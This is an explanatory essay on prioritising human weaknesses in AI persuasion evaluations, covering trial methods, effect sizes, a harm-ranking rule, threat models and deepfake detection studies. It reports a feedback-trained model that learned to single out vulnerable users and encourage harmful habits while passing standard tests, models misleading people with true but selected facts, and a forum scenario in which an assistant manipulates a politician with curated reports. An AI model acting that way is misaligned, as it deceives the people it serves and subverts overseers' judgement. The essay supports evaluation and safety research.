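# Which human weaknesses AI persuasion evaluations should test first

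## Persuasion evaluations and human weaknesses

A persuasion evaluation tests whether an AI system can change what people believe or do, and whether it tries to. University researchers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, run these tests, and some AI companies publish results alongside new models. Persuasion covers any use of communication to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, for good or ill. Examples include a chatbot talking a smoker into quitting or a pensioner out of her savings. Evaluators worry mostly about cases like the pensioner's, but also about AI systems that win over the people whose job is to check them.

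How well such a system persuades depends partly on the listener. People have many weaknesses, meaning regular features of perception, judgement, emotion or social behaviour that someone else can use to steer them. Trials with human participants are expensive, so evaluators have to choose which weaknesses to test first.

### How a trial works

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults that followed what has become the usual sequence. Participants first gave their views on one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They then chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. They were randomly assigned to a treatment group, where the model was instructed to get them to sign, or a control group, where it discussed something neutral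 and non-political. Afterwards they rated the petition again and were invited to sign it. The researchers counted only people who opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and finished signing. The persuasive chat raised signing by 12.8 percentage points over the control group in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

The control group is needed because people's answers drift between two measurements even when no one is trying to persuade them. Lipsey and colleagues (2012), in *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions*, a guide for education researchers, give an invented example in which aggression scores rise over a year from 17.7 to 23.8 in schools with a conflict-resolution programme and from 17.6 to 27.4 in schools without one. Without the second group, the programme would seem to have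 failed. What the control group does also matters. Giving it a neutral chat lets researchers measure the whole effect of the persuasive one. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, instead gave their control group cards that already favoured one side, so their comparison measures only what a conversation adds to slanted reading.

The petition experiments suggest that ratings are a poor substitute for offering people a real action, although asking for a second rating is much cheaper. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for the petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Filling the chat with information about the issue worked well for changing attitudes but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures.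 The signatures are also limited evidence, because the researchers paid people to take part in the conversation and signing takes little effort.

All of this measures efficacy, meaning how far people's beliefs or actions change after exposure to the model. Measuring propensity, meaning how often a model attempts manipulation whether or not it works, requires a person or another model to read what it wrote. Evaluators can study propensity with simulated users at a fraction of the cost. They cannot learn much about efficacy that way, because whether an argument succeeds depends on who reads it and what they already thought, as Gausen (2025) pointed out in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the UK institute's research.

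### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), which divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. It can operate below awareness, or it can stir up a fear or desire that the person notices but that still overrides their better judgement. Deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs. People can, at least in theory, resist persuasion, so the term excludes coercion, which confronts them with an incentive they cannot resist, such as an imminent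 threat of violence.

These definitions are clear, but El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between the two kinds of persuasion is "hard to sustain in practice". They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. One can at least separate the two kinds of persuasion in that case. It is harder to do so when every sentence in an argument is true and supports the same side.

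Such an argument supplies relevant facts, so it seems to count as rational persuasion. Yet El-Sayed and colleagues also list cherry-picking among the techniques that can contribute to harmful persuasion, because it draws attention away from facts that may matter more. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) identify the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no bright line.

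In one experiment, an AI model used mostly true claims to strengthen mostly false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue for it. When allowed to lie, the model raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When told to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it failed to make the case in about 15% of conversations, and the average rise fell to 4.6 points. When it did make the case, it kept 64% of its former effect. An automated fact-check rated only 5.9% of its claims false, but rated about nine in ten of the conspiracy theories false.

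Researchers call this paltering. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, it is deception because it instils false beliefs, even though the model told few outright lies. A checker who goes through the transcript sentence by sentence will miss it. *RCMN* (2026), a scheme for classifying misleading public statements, has a more useful test, which is how far the interpretation a message encourages diverges from the one the evidence and context warrant. A one-sided case for a well-supported conclusion passes this test, but a one-sided case for chemtrails fails it.

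It also matters whether the listener knows that someone is arguing a side. A jury expects a defence lawyer to leave things out, but people don't expect this of a chatbot that looks like a neutral assistant. Evaluators can change that expectation by telling participants that the chatbot is arguing a side. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a warning that the AI had instructions to win the participant over to a stated answer. This kind of warning removes the covertness that Jones and Bergen treat as the mark of manipulation, but it doesn't supply the facts the AI leaves out.

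A true but one-sided argument is probably best classed as manipulation when it leads people to a conclusion that the fuller evidence would not support and the speaker hides that the evidence was selected. Reasonable evaluators will disagree about cases that meet only one of these conditions. The trials described so far all told the model which side to take, so their results mix rational persuasion with manipulation in unknown proportions.

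This does not settle whether a language model can intend to mislead anyone. Ordinary definitions of lying require a speaker to disbelieve what they say and want others to believe it, and philosophers dispute whether these ideas apply to language models. Jones and Bergen avoid the dispute by defining deception by its effect on the listener, which is enough for measuring harm to people.

### Five families of weakness and a sixth route

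Writers on the subject usually sort weaknesses into five families. Perceptual weaknesses are limits on what people can see and hear, such as being unable to tell a synthetic voice from a real one. Heuristic weaknesses come from mental shortcuts. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes these shortcuts as fast, automatic rules that trade accuracy for efficiency. One is anchoring, the tendency to lean too heavily on the first figure or suggestion. A standard example of an emotional weakness is guilt, since people who expect to feel guilty about refusing a request comply more often. As an example of an addictive weakness, Gausen reported a month-long trial with 3,500 people in which participants sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Social weaknesses include pressure to conform, as when a chatbot tells someone that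 most people would disapprove of their choice.

The five families help organize the weaknesses, but nobody should rely on them too heavily. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for governing human-like AI, also has five categories, but different ones (physical, emotional, cognitive, autonomy and relational), and it notes that a single interaction routinely falls under several. For example, a phone call in a cloned voice from a "grandson" who needs bail money within the hour exploits perception, fear and family loyalty at once. These features are not defects in general, since going with the majority or trusting a familiar voice serves people well on most days, which is why the habits persist.

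People also accept claims that they have no means of checking, a route to persuasion that fits none of the five. This is hardly a bias, since nobody can verify more than a small part of what they know, and people learn almost everything by believing well-informed sources. But the same habit works just as well for a bad source. In the first of Costello and colleagues' experiments, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects was too small to distinguish from chance.

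Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people judge an AI model better when they can check its answers. Participants answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a model. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whether to trust the model. The accurate model persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate model persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, with no reliable difference. So people can judge a source quite well when they find out whether it was right, but few conversations about medicine, politics or money provide that feedback.

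AI systems are also unusually well equipped to use this route because they can produce claims faster than anyone can weigh them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the models more persuasive. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. After the debaters had trained against the AI, it still led by 4.1 points, but the lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed. The five families of weaknesses don't cover this result, so the list needs the sixth route.

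### Reading the numbers

Studies measure persuasion on different scales, and effect sizes put them on a common one. The usual measure is d, the difference between the average of the treated group and the average of the control group, divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical individual sits from the average):

d = (treated average − control average) / standard deviation

If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, d determines what share of the treated group scores above the control average. That share is 50% when there is no effect, about 58% at d = 0.2, about 69% at 0.5 and about 79% at 0.8. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested calling these three values of d small, medium and large. The labels are now widely used, but they don't show how important an effect is. WISE's *Effect Sizes Review*, a teaching page on statistics, points out that aspirin's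 effect on heart attacks is below 0.10 and still well worth having.

Comparing effects by d can be misleading because d divides the change by the sample's standard deviation, so the same change looks bigger among people with similar starting scores. Costello and colleagues recruited only people who were unsure about their conspiracy theory, so starting scores were close together and a rise of 13.6 points equaled 1.19 standard deviations. In a more mixed sample with a standard deviation of 30 points, the same rise would be about 0.45 standard deviations.

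Percentage points are simpler. They are the difference between two percentages. If the share of people who sign a petition rises from 5% to 8%, that is a rise of three percentage points and 60% more signatures. A rise from 40% to 43% is also three points, but only 7.5% more signatures. Some studies use the term for a shift in average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the debating trials. A lead of 4.1 points there does not mean that an extra 4.1% of people changed their minds.

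Any of these figures can mislead if it comes from a skewed set of results. Publication bias inflates average effects when null results go unpublished. If ten laboratories test a trick and only the three that saw it work publish, readers average only those three. Preregistration means that researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, so that they cannot quietly pick whichever outcome looked best. Replication means running a study again with new participants to see whether the result recurs.

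Published findings in the social and behavioural sciences often fail to replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, mostly with samples large enough to detect the original effect, and found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 of them, or 55%. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which for two equal groups is roughly a fall from d = 0.5 to d = 0.2. Some shrinkage was bound to happen, because the paper retested only claims that had come out positive the first time. Even so, a large preregistered trial that found d = 0.2 is a stronger reason to put a weakness near the top of the list than an older laboratory effect of d = 0.5 that nobody has repeated.

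## Exploitability, persistence and harm as criteria

A weakness matters for evaluation if an AI system can exploit it, the resulting change lasts, and that change causes harm. Researchers can quantify all three, but their estimates are less reliable for persistence than for exploitability, and least reliable for harm.

### Measuring each criterion

Exploitability is how much a realistic AI system can change behaviour or belief through a given weakness, after correction for biased research. The most useful way to express it is as a share of people. Economists who study advertising and election campaigns use the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, describe as the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and did not already agree with it:

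f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the message asks, eT and eC are the shares who received it, and y0 is the share who would have done it anyway. In their example, leaflets urging people to vote raise turnout by only one percentage point, but the persuasion rate is 50%. Only 10% of the treatment group got a leaflet and 80% of people would have voted regardless, so just 2% of the group both got a leaflet and needed persuading. A one-point rise in turnout means that half of them were persuaded.

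For ranking weaknesses, it is better to skip the last step and count changes among everyone exposed, which gives 10% in the leaflet example. Either way, the figure is a net change. If a leaflet annoys one voter into staying at home and prompts another to vote, the two cancel out, so the number of people affected may be larger than the calculated figure. Evaluators should also enter unreplicated laboratory effects at well below their published size.

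Persistence is how long the change lasts once the influence stops, and how hard it is to undo. Measuring it takes at least one follow-up survey. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. If the effect fades at a constant rate, its half-life is a little over three and a half weeks, or about six weeks when measured by an index that averages three related questions. Two measurements are not enough to tell whether the remaining effect keeps fading or levels off.

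A change that fades with a constant half-life has the same total effect over time as one that stays at full strength for 1.44 times that half-life (the half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2) and then disappears. A half-life of one month therefore amounts to 1.44 months at full strength for each person affected.

Sometimes the damage outlasts the belief that caused it. *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (jsteinhardt, 2026) describes scammers who used live deepfaked video to pose as the finance chief and other staff of the engineering firm Arup. They got an employee to wire $25.6 million in 15 transactions. The employee had to believe them only until the transfers went through. In cases like this, evaluators should measure how long the damage lasts and ignore how long the belief lasted.

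Harm is the damage done to the person or to others when the influence succeeds. Akbulut and colleagues call this outcome harm and distinguish it from process harm, the wrong of subverting someone's reasoning, which occurs even when the attempt fails. They use a model's propensity to manipulate as a proxy for process harm and its efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm. Ranking weaknesses requires measuring outcome harm, which is harder because researchers cannot ethically cause serious damage to observe it. Akbulut and colleagues gave people low-stakes choices instead. Evaluators have to estimate the size of real harms from other sources, such as data on fraud losses or medical records.

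Evaluators also have to choose a unit for measuring harm. El-Sayed and colleagues list economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy harms, and there is no natural way to weigh an emptied savings account against a vote cast on false information. Anyone who puts both on one scale is making a value judgement and ought to publish the weights they used.

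### A working rule

The ranking of weaknesses here uses a rule made for the purpose:

expected harm per person exposed = share of people changed × how long the change lasts × harm per unit of time

Multiplying the result by the number of people exposed gives a total. The rule is a version of the usual definition of risk, which *AI Harmonics* (2025) gives as the probability of an adverse event multiplied by its expected impact. An example with invented numbers shows how it behaves:

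| Weakness | Share changed | Duration | Harm per month | Expected harm per person exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 100 | 1.44 months | 1 unit | 0.144 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 12 months | 200 units | 2.4 |
| B, if milder | 1 in 1,000 | 12 months | 10 units | 0.12 |

Weakness A fades with a half-life of one month. Weakness B changes a hundredth as many people as A but scores about 17 times higher if it does 200 units of harm a month. B scores lower than A only if its harm is below 12 units a month, so an evaluator who is sure that the harm is far above 12 doesn't need the exact figure to rank them. Exposure can also change the order. If A reaches a million people and B reaches 50,000, A does more harm in total (144,000 units against 120,000), even with B at 200 units a month.

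The rule multiplies averages, so it underestimates the harm if the people who are easiest to change are also the ones who suffer most from the change.

### What averages hide

Weakness B would be very hard to detect in an ordinary trial. If 1,000 people talk to a chatbot and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of coming to serious harm, there is a 37% chance that none of them does. A trial would need about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and one case would prove little unless the researchers knew how often such harm happens without the chatbot. Average scores would not reveal the weakness either. If one person in 1,000 moves 50 points on a 100-point scale and nobody else moves, the average rises by 0.05 points.

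Records of real use cover far more people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, on whether they could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really theirs or to actions at odds with their values. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. These figures describe potential harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the problematic ones got more thumbs-up than usual, so evaluators cannot rely on user satisfaction to find the harm.

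OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Based on the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues give for ChatGPT, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The data do not show how many of these people got worse because of ChatGPT. The counts are also uncertain, because even an accurate test for something this rare can flag more healthy people than ill ones.

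Averages are even less informative when a model treats vulnerable users differently from everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In a therapy setting, only 2% of these users would reward the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged their habits, but still gave everyone else sensible advice. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). The researchers had written the hints into the simulated users' profiles, and vulnerability may be harder to detect in real people.

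*Situating Vulnerability* argues persuasively that recruiting people from vulnerable groups isn't enough. Someone who is hard to exploit may become easy to exploit after a divorce or a lost job. A person who judges facts well may still misjudge a companion's affection. Harm can also build up over many messages that each look fine. So evaluators would do better to recruit people by their circumstances and read whole conversation histories. Children are the main exception, because what they write often doesn't show the risk to them.

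Another option is to rank each weakness by its worst score instead of an average. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes this approach for classifying research on deceptive AI. Each project is scored on severity, reversibility, scale, the vulnerability of the people affected and the number of ethical principles at stake. The worst of the five scores decides how strict the precautions must be, so a low average cannot hide a critical risk. However, the scheme ignores likelihood. Almost any weakness could contribute to a death in some scenario, so nearly all of them would tie for first place, and the ranking would not help evaluators with a limited budget choose what to test. The scheme works better as a check on the multiplication rule. When a weakness scores low on that rule but could plausibly lead to a death, evaluators should recheck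 the numbers they put in.

### Importance and the value of testing

A weakness can be very important without being a good one to test next, because its effects may already be well known. Smoking harms far more people than any new drug does, but regulators demand trials of the drug because the harms of smoking are already established.

Human persuaders can be effective without AI. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate that door-to-door canvassing in New Haven in 1998 had a persuasion rate of 15.6%, against 1.0% for leaflets with the same content. If a chatbot only matched the canvassers' rate, it would matter because of how many people it could reach and how cheaply. The share of people changed should therefore exclude those whom human persuaders would have changed with the same money.

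The value of a test also depends on how unsure evaluators are and on whether the result would change a decision. Suppose they think weakness B is equally likely to do 200 units of harm a month (a score of 2.4) or 10 (a score of 0.12), so its expected score is 1.26. If the developer can build only one safeguard, against either A or B, it will choose B without a test. A perfect test would have a 50% chance of making it switch to A, and switching would gain 0.024 units per person (A's 0.144 minus B's 0.12). The test is therefore worth an average of 0.012 units per person exposed.

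Suppose instead that the developer must decide whether to install a safeguard that removes B's harm but makes the product less useful, by 1 unit per person. Without a test, the developer installs it, because 1 is less than the expected harm of 1.26. With the test, the developer learns half the time that the harm is only 0.12, leaves the safeguard out and avoids a net loss of 0.88 units per person. The same test is now worth 0.44 units per person, more than 35 times as much as before, although weakness B has not changed.

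Before a trial starts, evaluators can ask the developer which results would make it change or delay a release. If none would, the evaluators should probably spend the money on a different trial.

### Mass political influence

The rule leaves open whose harm counts, and people who worry about AI persuasion disagree about that. Most of them have in mind one of three threat models, which are accounts of who might be influenced, how, and what damage would follow.

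Some people worry mainly about elections and public opinion. A shift of one or two percentage points among millions of voters can decide a close race, and the winner governs everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues argue more generally that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. An evaluator with this concern would start with claims people cannot check, because a stream of plausible facts can move a large audience a little. Pressure to conform would come next, and attachment would rank near the bottom.

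Chen and colleagues give the best reply, that voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. Most trials skip this step by paying people to take part. When the researchers advertised a political chatbot on Meta and offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages. They estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. They also estimate that each vote would cost $48 to $74 with chatbots, depending on how they recruited people, and $100 with video advertisements.

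That makes chatbots look cheaper, but the assumptions behind the comparison heavily favour them. The researchers assumed that a chatbot would work as well in a real campaign as in their survey, while a video would keep only 1% of its survey effect. The 1% was the lowest guess from a panel of 12 experts, and the median was 14%. At 14%, by the same arithmetic, a vote won by video would cost about $7.

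The point about exposure is weaker than it was, though, because a company that slanted its own assistant would pay nothing to reach people who already ask it about politics. Chen and colleagues expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots, and the models they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. To assess this threat model, evaluators still need to know how many people get political advice from an assistant, and usage records would show this better than another persuasion trial.

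### Harm to individual users

Others give priority to harm to individual users, because the worst outcomes include financial ruin and suicide. Writers on AI safety forums have argued that one-off persuasion is overrated and that the bigger danger is dependence, meaning continued use that a person finds hard to reduce despite the harm it does. They argue that brief contact rarely changes people, since political advertising barely moves votes and classic sales tricks, such as opening with a small request, have weak effects. They add that even in the large trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the only robust change in behaviour with money at stake involved about a dollar of bonus pay.

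A companion or assistant, by contrast, can interact with a user for months, and talking every day can renew a change before it fades. If daily contact sustained the change produced through weakness A for a full year, A's score would rise from 0.144 to 1.2, even if the system were no more persuasive in any single conversation.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum essay from the GPT-3 era, supports this with an evolutionary argument. Our ancestors had good reason to resist manipulation, so a stranger should not be able to talk people into important changes quickly. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, and AI companions could come to have similar influence. The essay gave a 30% chance that a companion with about as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated partner would become possible at least a year before AI that can plan over long periods, but described the figure as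 very made-up.

On this view, evaluations should test attachment and habit first. Emotional pressure comes next, then convincing fakes, because fraud uses both. Pressure to conform is a lower priority.

The forum argument relies on a claim about averages, that short contacts rarely work, but a fraudster who contacts 10,000 people can make a living from five of them. The evidence on dependence is also mostly correlational, as the same writers admit, and lonely people may simply use chatbots more. They are right that the duration of contact deserves more attention than it gets in seven-minute experiments, but that supports testing dependence more, not testing fraud less.

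### Influence over the people who decide about AI

People who fear losing control of AI tend to worry about a much smaller audience of officials, regulators and the company staff who judge whether a model is safe to release. If an assistant has 1,000 such users and 100 million ordinary ones, and sways the same share of each group, swaying one of the 1,000 has to do 100,000 times as much harm as swaying an ordinary user to produce the same total. That ratio is not absurd for someone who could approve a dangerous system.

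A scenario from the forums shows how this could happen without special eloquence. For months an assistant gives a politician good advice about budgets and bills, and once, when she ignores a warning, she suffers serious consequences. Then it tells her that a trusted adviser is working against her. The same system supplies the reports that seem to confirm this, and when she asks for the other side, it shows her the weakest counter-arguments. She has no more reason to doubt the claim about her adviser than the hundreds of true claims before it. On this threat model, evaluators would first test deference to AI advice, meaning the habit of adopting an AI's recommendation without weighing it independently. Claims people cannot check would come second, and emotional pressure would be a much lower priority.

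One forum reader objected that politicians have always had advisers who exaggerate the threats in their own field, and that democracy has survived them. The reader thought the serious danger starts only when officials can no longer follow the reasoning at all, and that "persuasion" is then the wrong word. Whatever the term, the comparison with human advisers holds only while advisers disagree with one another. A minister with three biased advisers can check their advice against each other, which is no longer possible if everyone in the ministry consults the same model. Evaluators can already test part of this problem by measuring how often experts follow wrong AI advice.

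Someone who counts persuasion as one of a misaligned system's tools will rank the threat much higher than someone who counts it as a separate problem. *Risks from AI persuasion* guesses that persuasion, counted separately, is about a tenth as serious as standard alignment failure, in which powerful AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. It also suggests that about a quarter of catastrophes resembling alignment failure would involve persuasion on the scale of a whole society, and that nearly all would involve some deception. Nobody has data on how much harm one misled official would do, so the rule can offer only a break-even figure here, like the 12 units a month at which B overtakes A.

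## Hidden signals and convincing fakes

Discussions of perceptual weaknesses often group two of them together. People may respond to signals they don't notice, such as a word flashed on a screen too briefly to read, but this effect is tiny where it exists at all. People may also mistake a fake voice, face or video for a real one, which happens in almost every experiment designed to test for it.

### Signals people do not notice

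The popular belief in hidden persuasion owes a lot to a hoax. In 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised sales of Coca-Cola at a cinema by inserting frames that read "Drink Coca-Cola!" into films. He could never reproduce the result, and in 1962 he admitted that the experiment was a gimmick to attract customers to his failing business. A 1996 meta-analysis pooled the results of 23 studies of subliminal advertising, which people don't consciously perceive, and found little or no effect. The European Union has nonetheless banned harmful subliminal techniques in AI systems.

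Newer evidence comes from research on machine vision. An adversarial image is a picture whose pixels have been changed slightly to make an image-recognition program mislabel it, for example as a dog instead of a cat. People usually see only a bit of noise. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether the same changes sway people who see the picture only briefly. Their 38 participants saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that interrupted visual processing, and then chose between two answers, such as "cat" or "dog", by pressing a button. In some trials neither answer was right. For example, the picture might show an aeroplane altered so that machines would label it a dog. Participants chose the machines' answer more often than the 50% expected by chance.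 When one of the answers was right, the changes caused more mistakes than the same changes turned upside down, so noise alone does not explain the result.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put that increase in mistakes at 4 to 9 percentage points. This is probably not a replication, since the figure comes from 38 people in groups of the same sizes as in the 2018 paper. But they also ran three new experiments, each with about 390 people, who could look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph, of an omelette for instance, and chose the one that looked more like a cat. Their choices matched the machines' about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In one of these experiments, with the faintest changes (2 brightness levels out of 256),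 people chose the matching image 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the images chose it 85% of the time.

These shifts appeared when the picture gave people no good reason to prefer either answer. When participants had unlimited time to say whether a single picture showed a cat or a dog, even a strong alteration raised errors only from 8.9% to 13.5%, and some of that increase may have come from noise covering useful details. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that agreement between people and machines on adversarial images fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answers. That paper came three years before these experiments, so it isn't direct evidence against them, but it is a reason to have them repeated independently.

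The experiments also don't show that anyone could use the effect to persuade. Elsayed and colleagues speculated that someone could alter a politician's photo to make the politician look more or less trustworthy. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues still listed this as an open question.

Exploitability is therefore very low. The effect shifts 2 to 7 choices in 100, and only when people are otherwise undecided. Persistence is unknown, but there is little reason to expect a faint preference to outlast the picture that caused it. Harm per person is also low, because someone nudged between two nearly equal options loses little. The best argument for concern is scale, since software could alter millions of pictures automatically and a weak effect can still be reliable across a population. To swing an election, though, the effect would have to carry over from "looks more like a cat" to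 "deserves my vote" and compete with everything else voters know about the candidates.

One good experiment could settle most of this, and evaluators would not have to repeat it for every new model. Participants would choose between two unfamiliar candidates or products, with a small sum at stake and no time limit. One photo, picked at random, would be altered to look more trustworthy, and the other would be altered in the opposite direction. Afterwards the researchers would ask which photo looked altered, to check whether the signal was hidden. The trial would need about 4,900 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 52%. If a trial of that size found no effect, evaluators could reasonably drop the subject.

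### Telling real from synthetic

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener confused two real people with similar voices only 11% of the time, so listeners were not simply answering yes to every pair. Another 300 listeners, who knew that some clips were synthetic, correctly identified 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

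*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a newer and larger experiment, collected judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners matched a clone to its real speaker only 59% of the time, but this is less reassuring than it seems because they matched two real recordings of the same speaker only 69% of the time. The clones therefore passed 86% as often as the real voice did. In most trials the listeners could not name the speaker, and people are bad at matching voices they don't know.

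People distinguish real faces from AI-generated ones no better than if they guessed, and sometimes worse. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 2,203 students with an older face generator. The students could barely tell the two kinds apart, judging 67% of the real faces and 69% of the fake ones to be real. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, had ChatGPT invent people to match a set of real photographs. Their 110 participants judged about 80% of the invented faces to be real, but only 62% of the photographs, so they picked up on some difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. One explanation is that generators produce faces close to the average, which therefore seem familiar. By contrast, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) found that listeners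 tend to call cloned voices human, but no more often than they do real ones.

How well people spot fake video depends heavily on how it was made. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people watched silent clips. They caught 79% of the fakes that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description.

| Material | Study | Fakes identified | Real items identified |
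|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices | Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 67% |
| Faces made with ChatGPT | Kramer and colleagues | 20% | 62% |
| Faces from an older generator | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 31% | 67% |
| Altered videos of people talking | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 50% | 75% |
| Video from a written description | Sarfraz and colleagues | 43% | 64% |

Guessing would score 50% in either column. The 43% for video comes from only six clips, but *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also found weak performance with a larger sample and newer tools. In that study, 973 American adults judged silent everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, and got 62.5% right overall. Participants also overestimated their rank among other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were too sure of their individual answers were more willing to share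 the clips, although this is only a correlation.

All these figures probably overstate how well people spot fakes in daily life. Participants who have to label clips as real or fake are already on their guard, unlike someone scrolling through a feed or answering the phone. Several of the generators are also out of date.

Training helps a little in some cases. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary viewers caught 30% to 31% of synthetic faces and that people with exceptional face recognition caught 41%. Five minutes of training improved both groups, but it taught them to look for errors such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, which better generators will probably stop making. For voices, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues,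 2026) found no significant improvement after 30 listeners had 12 minutes of training with labelled examples. Based on the study's measure of sensitivity, an unbiased listener hearing good clones would have judged about 55% of clips correctly before training and 57% afterwards. A sample of 30 could easily miss a small benefit.

### From being fooled to acting on it

A fake voice is useful because it exploits a relationship the target already has. People help relatives because they trust them, and follow a boss's instructions because the boss has authority. Without such a relationship, believing the voice is real is not enough to make someone comply. Most people would refuse a stranger who called asking for $5,000, and a perfect clone of that stranger's voice would do no better. Urgency also matters, because a person in a hurry is less likely to hang up and call back on a known number.

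In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters got a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The fake audio cost $150. The same message in an unknown voice would have been easier to ignore. In the Arup fraud, too, the fake faces mattered because they belonged to the employee's colleagues. But authority is not enough if the fake is bad. In March 2022, a video appeared to show President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, but it was so crude that it probably fooled few people. These individual cases can't show how much trust, authority and urgency each contribute.

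A simple calculation shows why that gap matters more than another detection study:

share who act = share who believe the voice × share of believers who comply

If 80% of listeners already believe a cloned voice is real, a flawless clone could increase the number of victims by at most a quarter. Depending on who seems to be calling and what they want, one in ten believers might comply or only one in a thousand, a hundredfold difference in the number of victims.

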